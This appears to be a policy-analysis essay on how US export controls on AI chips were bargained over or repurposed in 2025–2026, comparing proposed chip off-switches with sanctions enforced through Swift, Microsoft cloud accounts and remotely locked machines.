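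In January 2025, the same administration, in its last days, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. One explicit objective was to keep leading computing capacity in the United States, so the rule was partly industrial policy. The Trump administration disliked it, and in May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. More than a year later, BIS had still not issued the promised replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026). Until November 2026, exporters had to work with a rule that was still in the regulations but that BIS had said it would not enforce.

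### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

Companies on the Entity List could often avoid its restrictions by using subsidiaries that weren't listed. In September 2025 BIS introduced the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. BIS would add their stakes together, so if one listed company owned 30% of a firm and another owned 25%, the firm would be covered. Smugglers can register new subsidiaries faster than officials can list them, and an ownership test removes the need to list each one.

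The Commerce rule also greatly increased the number of companies affected and required exporters to trace the owners of their customers. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quoted a technology lobbyist who feared American firms would be tied up searching ownership records. A former congressional China specialist replied that companies had known the rule was coming and would benefit from the clarity.

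Ten days after BIS introduced the affiliates rule, China announced new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Chinese goods the next day. The two governments then reached a truce, and in November 2025 BIS suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it by two months.

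The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the delay, and does not claim that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries or that the ownership test had failed. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. China's commerce ministry did give a reason when it continued its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months. It said it was carrying out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

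The affiliates rule was meant to close a loophole. Suspending it was a change of purpose, because the government left open a loophole it had judged worth closing, in return for something unrelated to who owns the subsidiaries.

### Chip-design software and ethane

The government had gone further in the spring of 2025, imposing controls it seems to have wanted mainly so that it could lift them. China had answered Trump's April tariffs by restricting rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American car makers and defence companies needed. The truce in May was supposed to ease those restrictions, but the Ascend warning strained the truce.

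Shortly before the next round of talks, in June, news reports revealed that the United States had restricted exports to China of chip design software and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. BIS had acted through "is-informed" letters, which notify a particular company that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters take effect without a published rule or public comment.

The letters to ethane exporters cited a risk of military use. Just Security finds this implausible, since ethane has little connection to military production and China could buy it elsewhere. It concludes that the restrictions were clearly meant to gain leverage. At the June talks, China agreed to resume more regular exports of critical minerals, and the United States agreed to withdraw restrictions it had imposed shortly before.

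Design software is a harder case, because a country needs it to make advanced chips and most of the best comes from American companies. A government could sincerely want to keep it from China. But if the stated reason for doing so had been the real one, a shipment of minerals would not have removed it.

### Licences in return for money

The US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in the summer of 2025, then asked for 15% of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms for its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was interested in trying the arrangement with other companies.

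Just Security identified two legal obstacles, the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the 2018 Act's ban on licence fees. The government could argue that the companies were paying on completed sales, not for consideration of their applications. That argument seems weak, because the companies could get the licences only by agreeing to pay, and the Act bans any fee "in connection with" an application. But a court would rule on the question only if someone sued. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to, since 85% of their Chinese revenue was better than none, and a rival or an ordinary taxpayer would struggle to show a judge that the payment had harmed them.

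The terms the government settled for the H200 in January 2026 avoid most of this difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it would consider each on its merits. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, explain how the government would collect its share. The finished chips come from Taiwan, but the exporter has to send them through an American testing laboratory before they can go to China. The government charges the 25% tariff when they enter the United States.

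The tariff is a tax on imports, not a tax on exports or a licence fee, although the chips come to America only because the licence requires it. Testing has a plausible security use, since it can confirm that a shipment contains what the licence allows, but a laboratory in Taiwan could do that too. The tariff's legal basis is a power to tax imports that threaten national security, which is an odd basis for taxing chips that enter the country only to be re-exported.

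Other licence terms mix security with industrial policy. Exporters must identify their customers' downstream users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely, and prevent unauthorised access. They must also certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of comparable American shipments. Protecting domestic buyers from a shortage is close to the purpose that Congress dropped in 2018.

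Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. If the controls were originally meant to limit China's computing power, the government greatly raised that limit and charged for doing so.

Press reports in 2026 also described plans to make very large chip exports conditional on investment in the United States. An investment in an American data centre isn't ordinarily considered a fee, so the 2018 Act's ban on fees might not apply. The plan would turn a licence meant to control where chips go into a way to attract capital. The law firm Morrison Foerster found no such condition among the main changes in BIS's November 2026 rule.

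### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to two powerful AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American developer Anthropic had released. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

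The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled access to both models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish its order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities".

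Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June to say it no longer needed a licence, and Fable was available again worldwide by 1 July. Lutnick said on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

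Keeping a dangerous capability from foreign adversaries is well within the 2018 Act, so on the stated reason, this applied an existing purpose to a new target. But nobody outside the government and the company can check that reason. The word "alignment" could refer to a security flaw that Anthropic fixed or to something broader that officials wanted from the company. With a published rule and a threshold, other developers would at least have known what to expect. The Diffusion Rule did control the weights of advanced models, but BIS had stopped enforcing it, and in November 2026 BIS deleted that control along with most of the rest of the rule, though it can still send letters.

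This is probably the closest thing so far to remote disablement by export control. It worked quickly because Anthropic controls the servers its models run on and could cut its customers off. BIS can't do the same to a chip that a Malaysian company bought last year, because a letter to Nvidia only stops future shipments. If the chip had an off-switch or an expiring licence that Nvidia controlled, a similar letter could disable it within hours or days, and the government might not have to publish that letter either.

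### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

BIS filed the extension of the affiliates suspension at 4.15 p.m. on 5 November 2026. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that several cabinet members went to the Oval Office at about 5 p.m. that day to argue for a tougher line on chip smuggling. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the government was relaxing one control for the sake of the truce while most of its senior officials wanted to tighten another.

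The dispute was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. Six sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action against suspected smugglers in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick had stalled. Lutnick reportedly warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China".

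Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had wanted to restrict Megaspeed but that only Commerce could do it. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the complaint that "Commerce has the pen". Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

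A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, Commerce said it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents visited the company with Singapore's police. Commerce probably would not have taken these steps if it had wanted to protect Megaspeed. The anonymous sources also had their own quarrel with Lutnick. Still, Trump's remark suggests that trade relations played some part in the delay.

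The rule that followed on 16 November closed a loophole that members of Congress had complained about for years. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the rule's aim. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

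BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Chip Security Act gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, but other parts of the government can evidently decide how a Secretary uses them.

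Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit on how much computing a data centre can provide to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries before its suppliers need a licence. It is 12 million TPP, and the rule applies when an exporter knows that its chips will go to such a data centre. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

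That is a small installation for training AI. BIS counts data centres that work as a single system as one, so an owner can't stay under the limit by splitting chips between buildings. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, that change of use can require a licence, even if the present owner was not involved in the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat concerns new chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no way to shut off the ones already installed. In May 2026, BIS (2026) had assured bona fide data centres that its guidance did not require them to stop using their chips "until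 further notice". A chip-level control would let BIS enforce an order to stop using them.

BIS required licenses for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries because it judged the risk of smuggling there to be higher than normal. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors. BIS added that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions. Such restrictions would use a trade penalty to support a security rule, the reverse of what happened with ethane.

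Four days after BIS announced the rule, Bessent, the official who had pushed hardest against Megaspeed, said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He was therefore content with the H200 deal.

### Sorting the changes

In the table, a new target is a product, company or country that the government newly restricts for an established reason. Lifting or suspending a control counts as a new purpose when the reason is unrelated to the danger that justified the control.

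| Date | Step | Reason given or reported | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Foreign direct product rule widened for Huawei | Huawei still obtained chips made abroad with American technology | Loophole closing |
| 2022 | Luxury goods to Russia restricted | Economic pain for elites | New purpose |
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips sold to China | Chinese military use of AI | New target |
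| October 2023 | Chip thresholds redrawn and more countries added | Redesigned chips and indirect routes | Loophole closing |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Partly to keep leading computing in the United States | New purpose |
| May–July 2025 | Design software and ethane restricted, then released | Military risk in the ethane letters; leverage according to Just Security | New purpose |
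| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15% of revenue | Revenue and access to the Chinese market | New purpose |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | Loophole closing |
| November 2025, extended November 2026 | Affiliates rule suspended | Trade truce | New purpose |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed with a 25% tariff | Keeping China dependent on American chips; revenue | New purpose |
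| 2026 | Reported plan to tie large exports to investment | Capital for the United States | New purpose, if adopted |
| June 2026 | Licence requirement for two Anthropic models | National security, with no published details | New target |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries | Rented chips and smuggling | Loophole closing |

Some of these labels are debatable. The 2018 Act partly treats American leadership in AI as a security interest in itself, and someone who agrees could move the Diffusion Rule and the H200 sales out of the last category. The 15% share and the ethane restrictions are harder to reclassify. The table also includes only prominent changes. BIS makes many routine ones that newspapers don't cover, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is.

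### Whether bargaining can serve security

The best defence of bargaining is that the United States needed the rare-earth magnets China was withholding, because American weapons manufacturers depend on them. If temporary limits on ethane and software restored magnet shipments, the bargain served one of the purposes listed in the 2018 Act, protecting the defence industry. China had already used rare earths as leverage in 2010, when it restricted exports to Japan during a political dispute. If the United States had refused on principle to bargain with its own controls, it would have needed another response, and tariffs had just failed.

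Defenders of the chip sales argue that selling China weaker chips would discourage it from developing its own and keep it dependent on the United States. By Caputo and Curi's account, Jensen Huang persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this. The strategy is coherent as a security policy, but there is little evidence that it works. Tang and Tran found no sign that the H200 policy had slowed China's drive for self-sufficiency. They cite reports that Beijing let some companies import foreign chips only if they also bought domestic ones. Beijing was later reluctant to let in more than a small part of the available H200s, which also suggests that it had noticed the danger of dependence.

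Licences give the seller some information that a ban does not, because a licensed buyer must name its users, while a smuggled chip comes with no paperwork. It is doubtful, however, that BIS can verify those names inside China.

Just Security's main objection is that one bargain makes the next demand harder to refuse. The United States used to insist that it would not trade export controls for commercial concessions, and China now has good reason to ask for more. Just Security cites reports that the administration froze new controls in summer 2025 to avoid upsetting trade talks. Allies are less likely to give up sales to China if they think Washington may later reverse the policy for a better trade deal. Chatham House adds that companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan must plan investments around changing American rules, and that other governments have reason to avoid relying on AI systems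 they don't control.

Just Security proposes that the government declare which controls are non-negotiable and keep bargaining over others, such as restrictions on old technology that China can easily buy elsewhere. This would help a good deal if the government could label its controls honestly. But it would be reluctant to label a control invented for leverage as a bargaining chip, because the control needs a security or foreign policy reason to be lawful under the 2018 Act and works better if the other side thinks it might be permanent. China and America's allies would have to guess which restrictions were serious, and after the ethane letters they can't simply trust the stated reasons.

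### Chip controls in the same hands

BIS would run chip-level controls under the same pressures. If the Commerce Department had been able to slow or stop chips after export in June 2025, negotiators would have had a stronger source of leverage than ethane, and one that could have affected computers buyers had already paid for. Some of them would probably have asked to use it, even in good faith. They could have cited the 2018 Act's broad foreign policy purpose, and BIS could have acted quickly by sending an is-informed letter.

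This history supports critics such as Vipra more directly than the wiretap case does, because it concerns the same agency, the same products and several of the same officials. It is weaker evidence that the government would shut off chips in an ally's data centre over a tariff. Doing so would be far more hostile than refusing a future sale, and would damage Nvidia as well as the ally. Trade pressure also led BIS to enforce less in the H20, H200 and affiliates cases.

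Relaxing a control for trade also changes its purpose, although function creep usually brings to mind officials using a system too much. Suppose location checks had shown hundreds of Megaspeed's chips in China, and a Secretary had set the evidence aside until after a summit. The tracking system would have stopped serving the purpose for which Congress made every honest customer accept it, without being used against anyone new.

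That possibility matters most to people who want chip controls as insurance against an AI emergency. A government might promise China, in return for magnets, not to use the controls, and still be keeping that promise when the emergency came. Critics have usually raised the opposite objection, that governments would use the controls too freely.

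## Sanctions enforced through bank messaging, cloud accounts and machines

An export control mostly stops future sales. A government can often do faster damage by cutting off something that a foreign company already uses every day, such as its link to other banks or its email. Governments have done this several times since 2012, usually by making a private company do it. A few machines have also been locked, or could be locked, from another country, and these are the most similar to an AI chip with an off-switch.

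### How banks came to depend on Swift

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries messages between banks. When a company in Milan pays a supplier in Mumbai, its bank sends the payment instruction through Swift, and the money moves separately, through accounts that banks hold with one another. A bank that can't exchange these instructions will struggle to make international payments.

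Banks founded Swift partly to avoid relying on a rival's messaging system. According to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the First National City Bank of New York was promoting its own system to other banks in the early 1970s. American and European banks set up Swift as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries were using it in 1977. By 2016 it had some 11,000 users in more than 200 countries.

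Every bank that joined made Swift more useful to the others. In 1997 the European Commission found that Swift had a monopoly and would have to admit more kinds of institution. The Commission meant to protect the institutions Swift had shut out, but its decision also made more institutions dependent on Swift.

### American access to the records

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to Swift's records in 1992. Swift refused, comparing itself to a telephone company, and told the officials to ask the banks. It kept to this position for most of the 1990s, but after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury served it with binding orders for data. Swift could not easily resist because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia.

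The Treasury used the data to trace terrorists' money, and the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. This case matches Koops's definition of function creep more closely than the wiretap or export-control cases do. Most banks had joined a service for sending payment instructions and did not know that American investigators were searching the messages. Many would probably have supported the purpose if asked.

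The disclosure angered European officials (Associated Press, 2010). From January 2010, Swift processed messages in two separate zones, one in Europe and one in the United States, so the US government needed European consent to keep receiving the European data. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement but accepted a revised one, which took effect on 1 August 2010.

The agreement's purpose limitation is far stricter than anything in the drafts of the Chip Security Act. The text, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010), allows the Treasury to use the data only against terrorism and its financing. The Treasury must keep the data apart from every other database and may not mine it for patterns. Before each search, an analyst must record a reason to believe that the person being searched for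 has a link to terrorism. The Treasury must delete unextracted data within five years. It must also send a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, and Swift can hand over the data only after Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible.

An EU review team concluded that the Treasury had followed the rules in the first six months. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2017) describes the fourth review, which covered the 22 months to the end of 2015. Analysts ran 27,095 searches in that period. European authorities had also come to rely on the programme, requesting 192 of its searches in those 22 months, up from 70 in the previous 17. They received more than 900 leads after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

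These reviews are fairly good evidence that the limit held, but the reviewers had some stake in the searches. Europol approved all 22 American requests in the period without asking for further information, which the Commission attributed to better paperwork from the Treasury. But Europol also initiated 74 of the search requests, so it was checking applications for data it wanted to use. The Treasury still would not disclose how many messages it received.

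The agreement also covered only the data that the Treasury obtained under it. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden alleged that the National Security Agency had accessed Swift's data by another route. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in force. A similar promise about a chip register would need to cover every agency that could access the data, and would still depend on the intelligence services obeying it.

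### Cutting off Iranian and Russian banks

These limits did not cover who could use Swift. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to Swift accusing Iran of using it to finance a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran, then banned companies such as Swift from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift (2012) announced on 15 March that it would disconnect the banks in two days, a move its chief executive called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

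This is a good example for people who favour this kind of leverage. Iran's foreign minister made ending the cut-off a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and many of the banks rejoined in January 2016, after Iran had reached a deal. The governments had used the cut-off for a stated aim and gave it up when they achieved that aim.

In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and demanded, over the EU's objections, that Swift cut Iran off again. Swift suspended some Iranian banks that November, although no European law required it to. Swift says it is neutral and has no authority to make sanctions decisions, and it calls the 2018 suspension an isolated event in the interest of financial stability. Farrell and Newman say Swift was responding to the threat of American sanctions, which seems the better explanation.

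This is a warning for plans to divide authority over chip controls among several countries. In 2012 the United States and the EU both wanted the banks removed, and it seemed that neither could easily have removed them alone. Six years later Swift gave way to the government that could hurt it more. A rule that several governments must approve a shutdown protects customers only if the company carrying out the shutdown can withstand the consequences of refusing an order from one of them.

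After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU adopted a ban on 1 March that cut seven Russian banks off from Swift, and Swift disconnected them on 12 March (Swift, 2022). The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, and Gazprombank, which was heavily involved in the energy trade, according to the law firm DLA Piper. European countries were still buying Russian gas and needed a way to pay for it. Sberbank lost its access in June. In July 2025 the EU extended the ban to any transaction between EU companies and the listed banks.

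Cutting banks off from Swift, which its chief executive had called unprecedented in 2012, had thus become a fairly ordinary part of sanctions policy. The EU adopted each ban openly and by law, so these extensions of Swift's use were authorised and, unlike the American data programme, not secret. They were still just as much a departure from banks' reasons for joining Swift.

### Watching and cutting off

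The political scientists Farrell and Newman use Swift to distinguish two kinds of power a government can gain from a network. The panopticon effect is the ability to learn what others are doing from the information that passes through a hub. (The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate.) The chokepoint effect is the ability to stop others from using the hub, or to punish them for using it.

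A government can watch others through a hub, or cut them off from it, only if the hub is hard to avoid and the government has physical or legal authority over it. It also needs domestic institutions, which differ for the two uses. To watch, it needs the power to demand records, and staff who can analyse them. To cut someone off, it needs the power to make a company refuse a customer, and usually an agency to decide which customers to refuse and to enforce the decision. If authority over the hub is divided, governments may have to cooperate.

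This explains why the United States could do more with banks than with the internet when Farrell and Newman were writing. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies, and American intelligence agencies collected a great deal of it. But Washington had few legal means to make those companies cut off foreigners, and several administrations believed that an open internet was good for American business and influence. For banks, the Treasury had an office that ran sanctions and could threaten foreign companies with penalties. The EU had Swift in its territory but no equivalent office, so it acted only when its members agreed.

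Location checks and usage reports would let a government see where AI chips are and how they are used, and expiring licences and off-switches would let it cut off their users. The United States already has legal authority over Nvidia, and BIS decides who may buy. But it lacks a hub that the chips depend on after the sale. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has no single point of control because there are so many sellers. Nvidia sells most new AI chips, but the chips already sold are spread among thousands of customers, much as oil is spread among sellers. A licence server would create a hub, because every chip would have to keep contacting it.

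Swift could disconnect users as well as monitor them, as any network operator can, so governments that wanted Iran removed needed only a new legal order. A chip that can only report its location offers some protection against a similar move from monitoring to cutting off users, unless a firmware update can add the ability to disable the chip.

### Nayara Energy's email

On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for its communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's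 complaint that it could not reach its own data despite having fully paid for its licences.

Microsoft decided how the EU's rule applied to an Indian customer. Nayara argued that nothing in American or Indian law required the suspension, and S&P Global quoted Nayara's complaint about Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. Microsoft does a great deal of business in the EU and had good reason to be cautious. Serving a sanctioned customer risks prosecution, while wrongly cutting off a customer usually risks only a lawsuit and some bad publicity.

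Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which asked Microsoft to respond on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) presented the outcome as a ruling. But because Microsoft had already restored the services, we can probably learn little from the case about whether it had been allowed to suspend them.

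Nayara, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, did have to reduce its refinery's output, but the loss of email had little to do with it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed the reduction to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts because of the sanctions. The company could switch email providers at short notice, but it could not have replaced a data centre full of chips so quickly.

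The reversal is encouraging, because a local court seems to have helped a customer against a foreign company within days. A court might find this harder with chips. An Indian court could order Nvidia's Indian subsidiary to renew a licence, but the subsidiary might be unable to obey if the signing key were in California and an American order forbade its use.

### The prosecutor's account in The Hague

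On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an order under which the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions, and violations can bring up to 20 years in prison or a fine of $1 million, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

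Who switched off the account is still in dispute. Microsoft told Danish journalists that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the court. That statement is consistent with Microsoft disconnecting the official, the court doing it, or the two agreeing on it.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was more definite when British MPs asked about the case in February 2026. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him saying that the court had made the decision, just as Parliament's technical staff decide whether an MP's email works. One MP replied that, without the sanctions, Khan would have had no reason to stop using the account. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's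 *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft returned to its earlier wording about being in contact throughout, but maintained that the court controlled its own users' access.

An American sanctions order led to the prosecutor losing email access in the Netherlands within about three months, without the approval of any European court or government. The order also affected people it did not name. Justice Info reported that the prosecutor's office slowed down for several months because nobody knew which activities might break the sanctions. By December 2025, the sanctions covered eleven judges and prosecutors.

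Microsoft kept serving the court as an institution, which suggests that American companies won't drop every customer Washington dislikes. Milward told the MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. That is true, and it restrains Microsoft, but much less when the alternative to cutting off a customer is a criminal penalty.

### Harvesters and lithography machines

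In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of them went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. The machines' satellite trackers showed where they were. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, did not make clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer had locked them.

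The dealership still owned the machines, so locking them protected the rightful owner and involved no sanctions rule, and few people outside Russia objected. The same capability worries some farmers, who depend on the manufacturer's software to run and repair tractors they have paid for. The lock also had limits, since the thieves were reportedly looking for someone to get around it and could in any case sell the machines for parts. Smugglers of AI chips could also look for a way around a lock, but they would gain little from selling parts, because most of a chip's value is in the part that the lock disables.

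ASML's machines are the closest to AI chips in value and importance. The Dutch company makes the only equipment that can print the most advanced chips, and some of its machines cost more than €200 million. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could remotely disable the machines it had sold to TSMC in Taiwan. American officials had asked what would happen to the machines if China invaded. ASML declined to comment.

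If ASML ever stopped TSMC's machines, TSMC would probably want it to. TSMC's chairman said in 2022 that nobody could run the company's factories after taking them by force, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. But no published rule sets out who could order a shutdown, or whether TSMC could refuse if the US and Dutch governments wanted one and Taiwan's government did not.

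| Case | Who decided | Under what rule | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian banks, 2012 | EU governments, under American pressure | EU sanctions | Two days after Swift's announcement |
| Iranian banks, 2018 | Swift, under threat of American sanctions | No EU rule; Swift cited financial stability | Six months after the US left the nuclear deal |
| Russian banks, 2022 | EU governments, with allies | EU sanctions | 11 days after the regulation |
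| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | Its own reading of EU sanctions | Within 10 days; restored within days of the lawsuit |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed between Microsoft and the court | American sanctions | Within about three months |
| Melitopol machines, 2022 | The dealer or John Deere | No sanctions rule; the machines were stolen | Before the thieves could use them |
| ASML machines in Taiwan | ASML, perhaps at governments' request | None published | Never used |

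Banks barred from Swift had several days' warning because the EU had to publish a law first. When a company acted on its own judgement or under private government pressure, the date was not published in an official journal for customers to check.

### What a chip control would add

Nvidia can already put pressure on its customers by stopping software updates, refusing to replace failed parts or ending technical support, and the US government could order it to do so. An off-switch would be worse mainly because it would work faster.

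A cut-off does serious harm only if it takes effect before the customer can find a replacement. Let d be the customer's loss for each day without the product, R the number of days it needs to replace it, and B the number of days before the cut-off makes the old product useless. The harm is then roughly

H = d × (R − B)

if R is larger than B, and close to zero otherwise.

A chip control could create leverage where almost none existed. Suppose a data centre would lose $1 million for each day without working chips and needs 300 days to install other ones. If Nvidia withdrew its support, the existing chips might stay useful for 600 days, long enough for the customer to replace them. If the chips had licences that expired after one day, the data centre would go 299 days without working chips and lose $299 million. These figures are invented, and a real loss of support would do harm gradually.

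A chip control would add much less for customers who rent their computing from an American cloud company, since that company can already suspend their accounts. It would make the most difference to customers who bought their own hardware to avoid this. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft offers a service called Azure Local, which can run some kinds of work for a time without an outside connection. That would protect a government department if Washington ordered Microsoft to suspend its cloud, but not for long if the processors in the department's servers also had to renew a licence.

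Supporters of chip controls can reply that this is the gap they want to close. A smuggler, or a developer training a dangerous model on its own chips, can ignore the suspension of a cloud account. A control that reached only customers whose accounts can already be suspended would add little protection. But a control that reaches the smuggler's data centre will also reach the British government's, and the people who run it would have to choose not to use it there.

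CNAS argues that chip controls could be more precise than export controls, and the same argument applies to sanctions. Nayara's employees lost their email because of EU sanctions linked to the company's Russian shareholder. An off-switch could stop one cluster of chips without affecting the rest of a company. This precision would reduce accidental harm, but it could also make officials more willing to use the switch, because they would have to justify harming fewer innocent people.

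### What the leverage has cost

Farrell and Newman expected governments to respond to this kind of pressure by isolating themselves or building their own networks. Russia began work on its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians discussed removing it from Swift. In 2024 the EU restricted its companies from connecting to that system, which extended its enforcement beyond Swift. Russian officials said in 2025 that nearly all of their trade with China was in roubles and yuan.

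China's system for payments in yuan, CIPS, opened in 2015 and handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than in the previous year. We can't attribute all of this growth to sanctions, because China also wanted wider use of its currency for commercial reasons. In mid-2025, only about 1,700 institutions were using CIPS, directly or through another bank, and many of them still sent their instructions through Swift, which had more than 11,000 institutions. The yuan accounted for about 3% of Swift payments by value at that time, and the dollar for nearly half.

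Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger to American power was that allies would leave, because they have the wealth and expertise to build alternatives. Their early attempts were feeble. After the United States left the Iran deal, Britain, France and Germany created a company called Instex to support trade with Iran without American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

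Cloud services have produced a stronger reaction. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source package, although Justice Info found that it still used Microsoft for other work. The same month the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software. In January 2026 France announced that its government departments would replace Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027. The research firm Gartner forecast that European spending on "sovereign" cloud infrastructure, which is meant to be safe from foreign control, would rise from about $7 billion in 2025 to nearly $13 billion in 2026.

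Not all of this is a response to sanctions. Schleswig-Holstein chose its new software before the news about the prosecutor's email, partly to save on licences. President Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 probably alarmed European governments more than one lost account did. Market shares had barely changed by 2025, when Synergy Research Group estimated that European providers held 15% of the European cloud market and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70%.

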